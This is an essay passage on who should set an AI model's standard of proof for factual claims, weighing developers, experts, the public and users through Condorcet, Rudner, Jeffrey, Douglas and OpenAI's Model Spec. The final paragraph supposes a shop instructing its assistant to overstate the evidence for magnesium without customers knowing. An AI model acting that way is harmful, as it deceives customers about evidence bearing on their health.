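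People can also supply evidence about what their community believes. For this, the developer needs a representative sample and should record how opinions are distributed. Such a poll is good evidence of public opinion, but a finding that 70 per cent of people believe magnesium works is poor evidence that it does.

Coyne suggests that a majority vote may be defensible for objective facts, based on the reasoning of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 101 raters judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 2 per cent. Adding raters therefore makes the majority more accurate on questions that people usually get right and less accurate on questions that they usually get wrong.

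Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of consulting people. A representative panel loses its claim to authority if the developer removes members who disagree with it. Coyne warns that a company could advertise public control while making the real decisions itself, and so seem less responsible for any harm that follows.

Some ways of combining evidence and authority make sense. People have reason to obey a jury partly because it is good at finding the truth and partly because its members were chosen at random. A public panel that heard from specialists before setting rules for an assistant might combine the two in a similar way.

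Coyne recommends separating the judgements that go into training and choosing a role for each. People who can supply evidence should judge whether an assistant has a medication dose right. Coyne thinks people with authority should decide whether it states who won the 2020 US election or declines to answer, even though the result is a fact. The standard of proof is more like the election question, because it concerns what an assistant should assert once the evidence has been gathered.

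### Voting on facts and voting on the costs of error

Critics of public control can object that votes can settle questions of value but not questions of fact, such as whether magnesium works. On this view, the public might decide how formal an assistant should be, but specialists should decide which factual claims it makes.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much better evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone.

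This reasoning underlies the cost-based threshold, and it lets the public vote on how bad a false yes is compared with a missed benefit. Suppose specialists put the chance that magnesium works at 60 per cent. If the public thinks the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the assistant may say yes. If the public thinks a false yes is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8 and the assistant should hedge, even though the specialists' estimate is still 60 per cent.

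Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. An assistant could likewise just report the 60 per cent. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is, which also requires enough evidence. An assistant also faces a practical problem, because it usually expresses doubt in words, and people take words like "likely" to mean very different probabilities.

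Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), claiming that the consequences of error matter even before anyone calculates a probability. In one example, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about how many tumours they showed. A pathologist judging a borderline slide risks causing needless regulation by calling it cancerous or leaving people exposed by calling it harmless. A probability based on such counts may already reflect the pathologists' view of which mistake is worse.

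If Douglas is right, developers can't fully separate the experts' job from the public's. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* proposes that assistants distinguish factual claims from value judgements, rather than presenting two sides of everything. That would help when people agree on the evidence and want different things, but less when values influenced how researchers classified their slides or chose which trials to include.

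### Developers, experts, the public and users

The best argument for letting developers set the standard is that someone must answer for the results. Coyne notes that when a company uses raters to extend its own judgement, it keeps full responsibility for what its assistant does. A company also has an interest in how its product speaks to customers. The main objection is that a handful of employees would then decide how much proof everyone else's questions require, which Coyne says risks elitism and paternalism. Those employees would also have a commercial reason to choose a standard that pleases users. OpenAI, itself a developer, argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) for AI that more people can help shape.

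Experts can judge the evidence better than anyone else. A pharmacologist can tell a well-run trial from a poor one, and on a question about doses, a representative sample of the public would mostly add mistakes. But she can't work out from the odds that a sleep drug will help how to weigh a wasted purchase against another year of bad sleep. Specialists can also share an error, as they did about the cause of ulcers, and an assistant whose standard depends on their agreement may hide the evidence against them.

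Members of the public, including some who never use the assistant, have a claim to help set the standard because they bear the consequences. A parent who believes a false claim about vaccines can put other people's children at risk. A representative panel could decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake for medical claims, financial claims and other broad categories, and leave specialists to estimate the probabilities. However, mistakes within a category can harm some people more than others. Most voters have healthy kidneys and might choose a low standard of proof for claims about supplements, while people with kidney disease would bear much of the harm. Coyne suggests that evidence or authority may sometimes call for weighting groups differently, but then someone has to choose the weights.

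The strongest reason for personalised standards is that users know their own circumstances best. Two people might both hear that magnesium has a 60 per cent chance of helping them. The first is healthy and thinks missing a benefit would be twice as bad as trying a useless tablet, so magnesium is worth trying for him at any probability above one third. The second has kidney disease and thinks a bad recommendation would be nine times as bad as a missed benefit, so she would want a probability above 90 per cent. An assistant could recommend the tablets to him and advise her against them, while giving both the same account of the trials. An experiment by He and colleagues, in which users could set the required confidence in the prompt, suggests that a model can learn to adjust its threshold in this way.

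The main objection is that users may not apply their chosen standard evenly. Someone who wants to be told she is right could ask for very little proof of claims she likes and a great deal of proof for the rest. Her choice may also affect other people, such as the manager she suspects of trying to force her out. A developer could reduce this problem by letting users decide how cautious the assistant's advice should be, but not what it reports about the evidence. OpenAI partly takes this approach. Users can ask for an argument from almost any point of view, but the assistant should not change its position on a factual question just to agree with them.

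The person who customises an assistant may not be the person who uses it. OpenAI gives businesses that build on its models wide freedom to change the default viewpoint, and acknowledges that their customers may not know about the change. It restricts such changes in ChatGPT, and its usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. But a shop that sells magnesium could still instruct its assistant to overstate the evidence for magnesium, and a customer could not easily tell whose standard of proof it was using.
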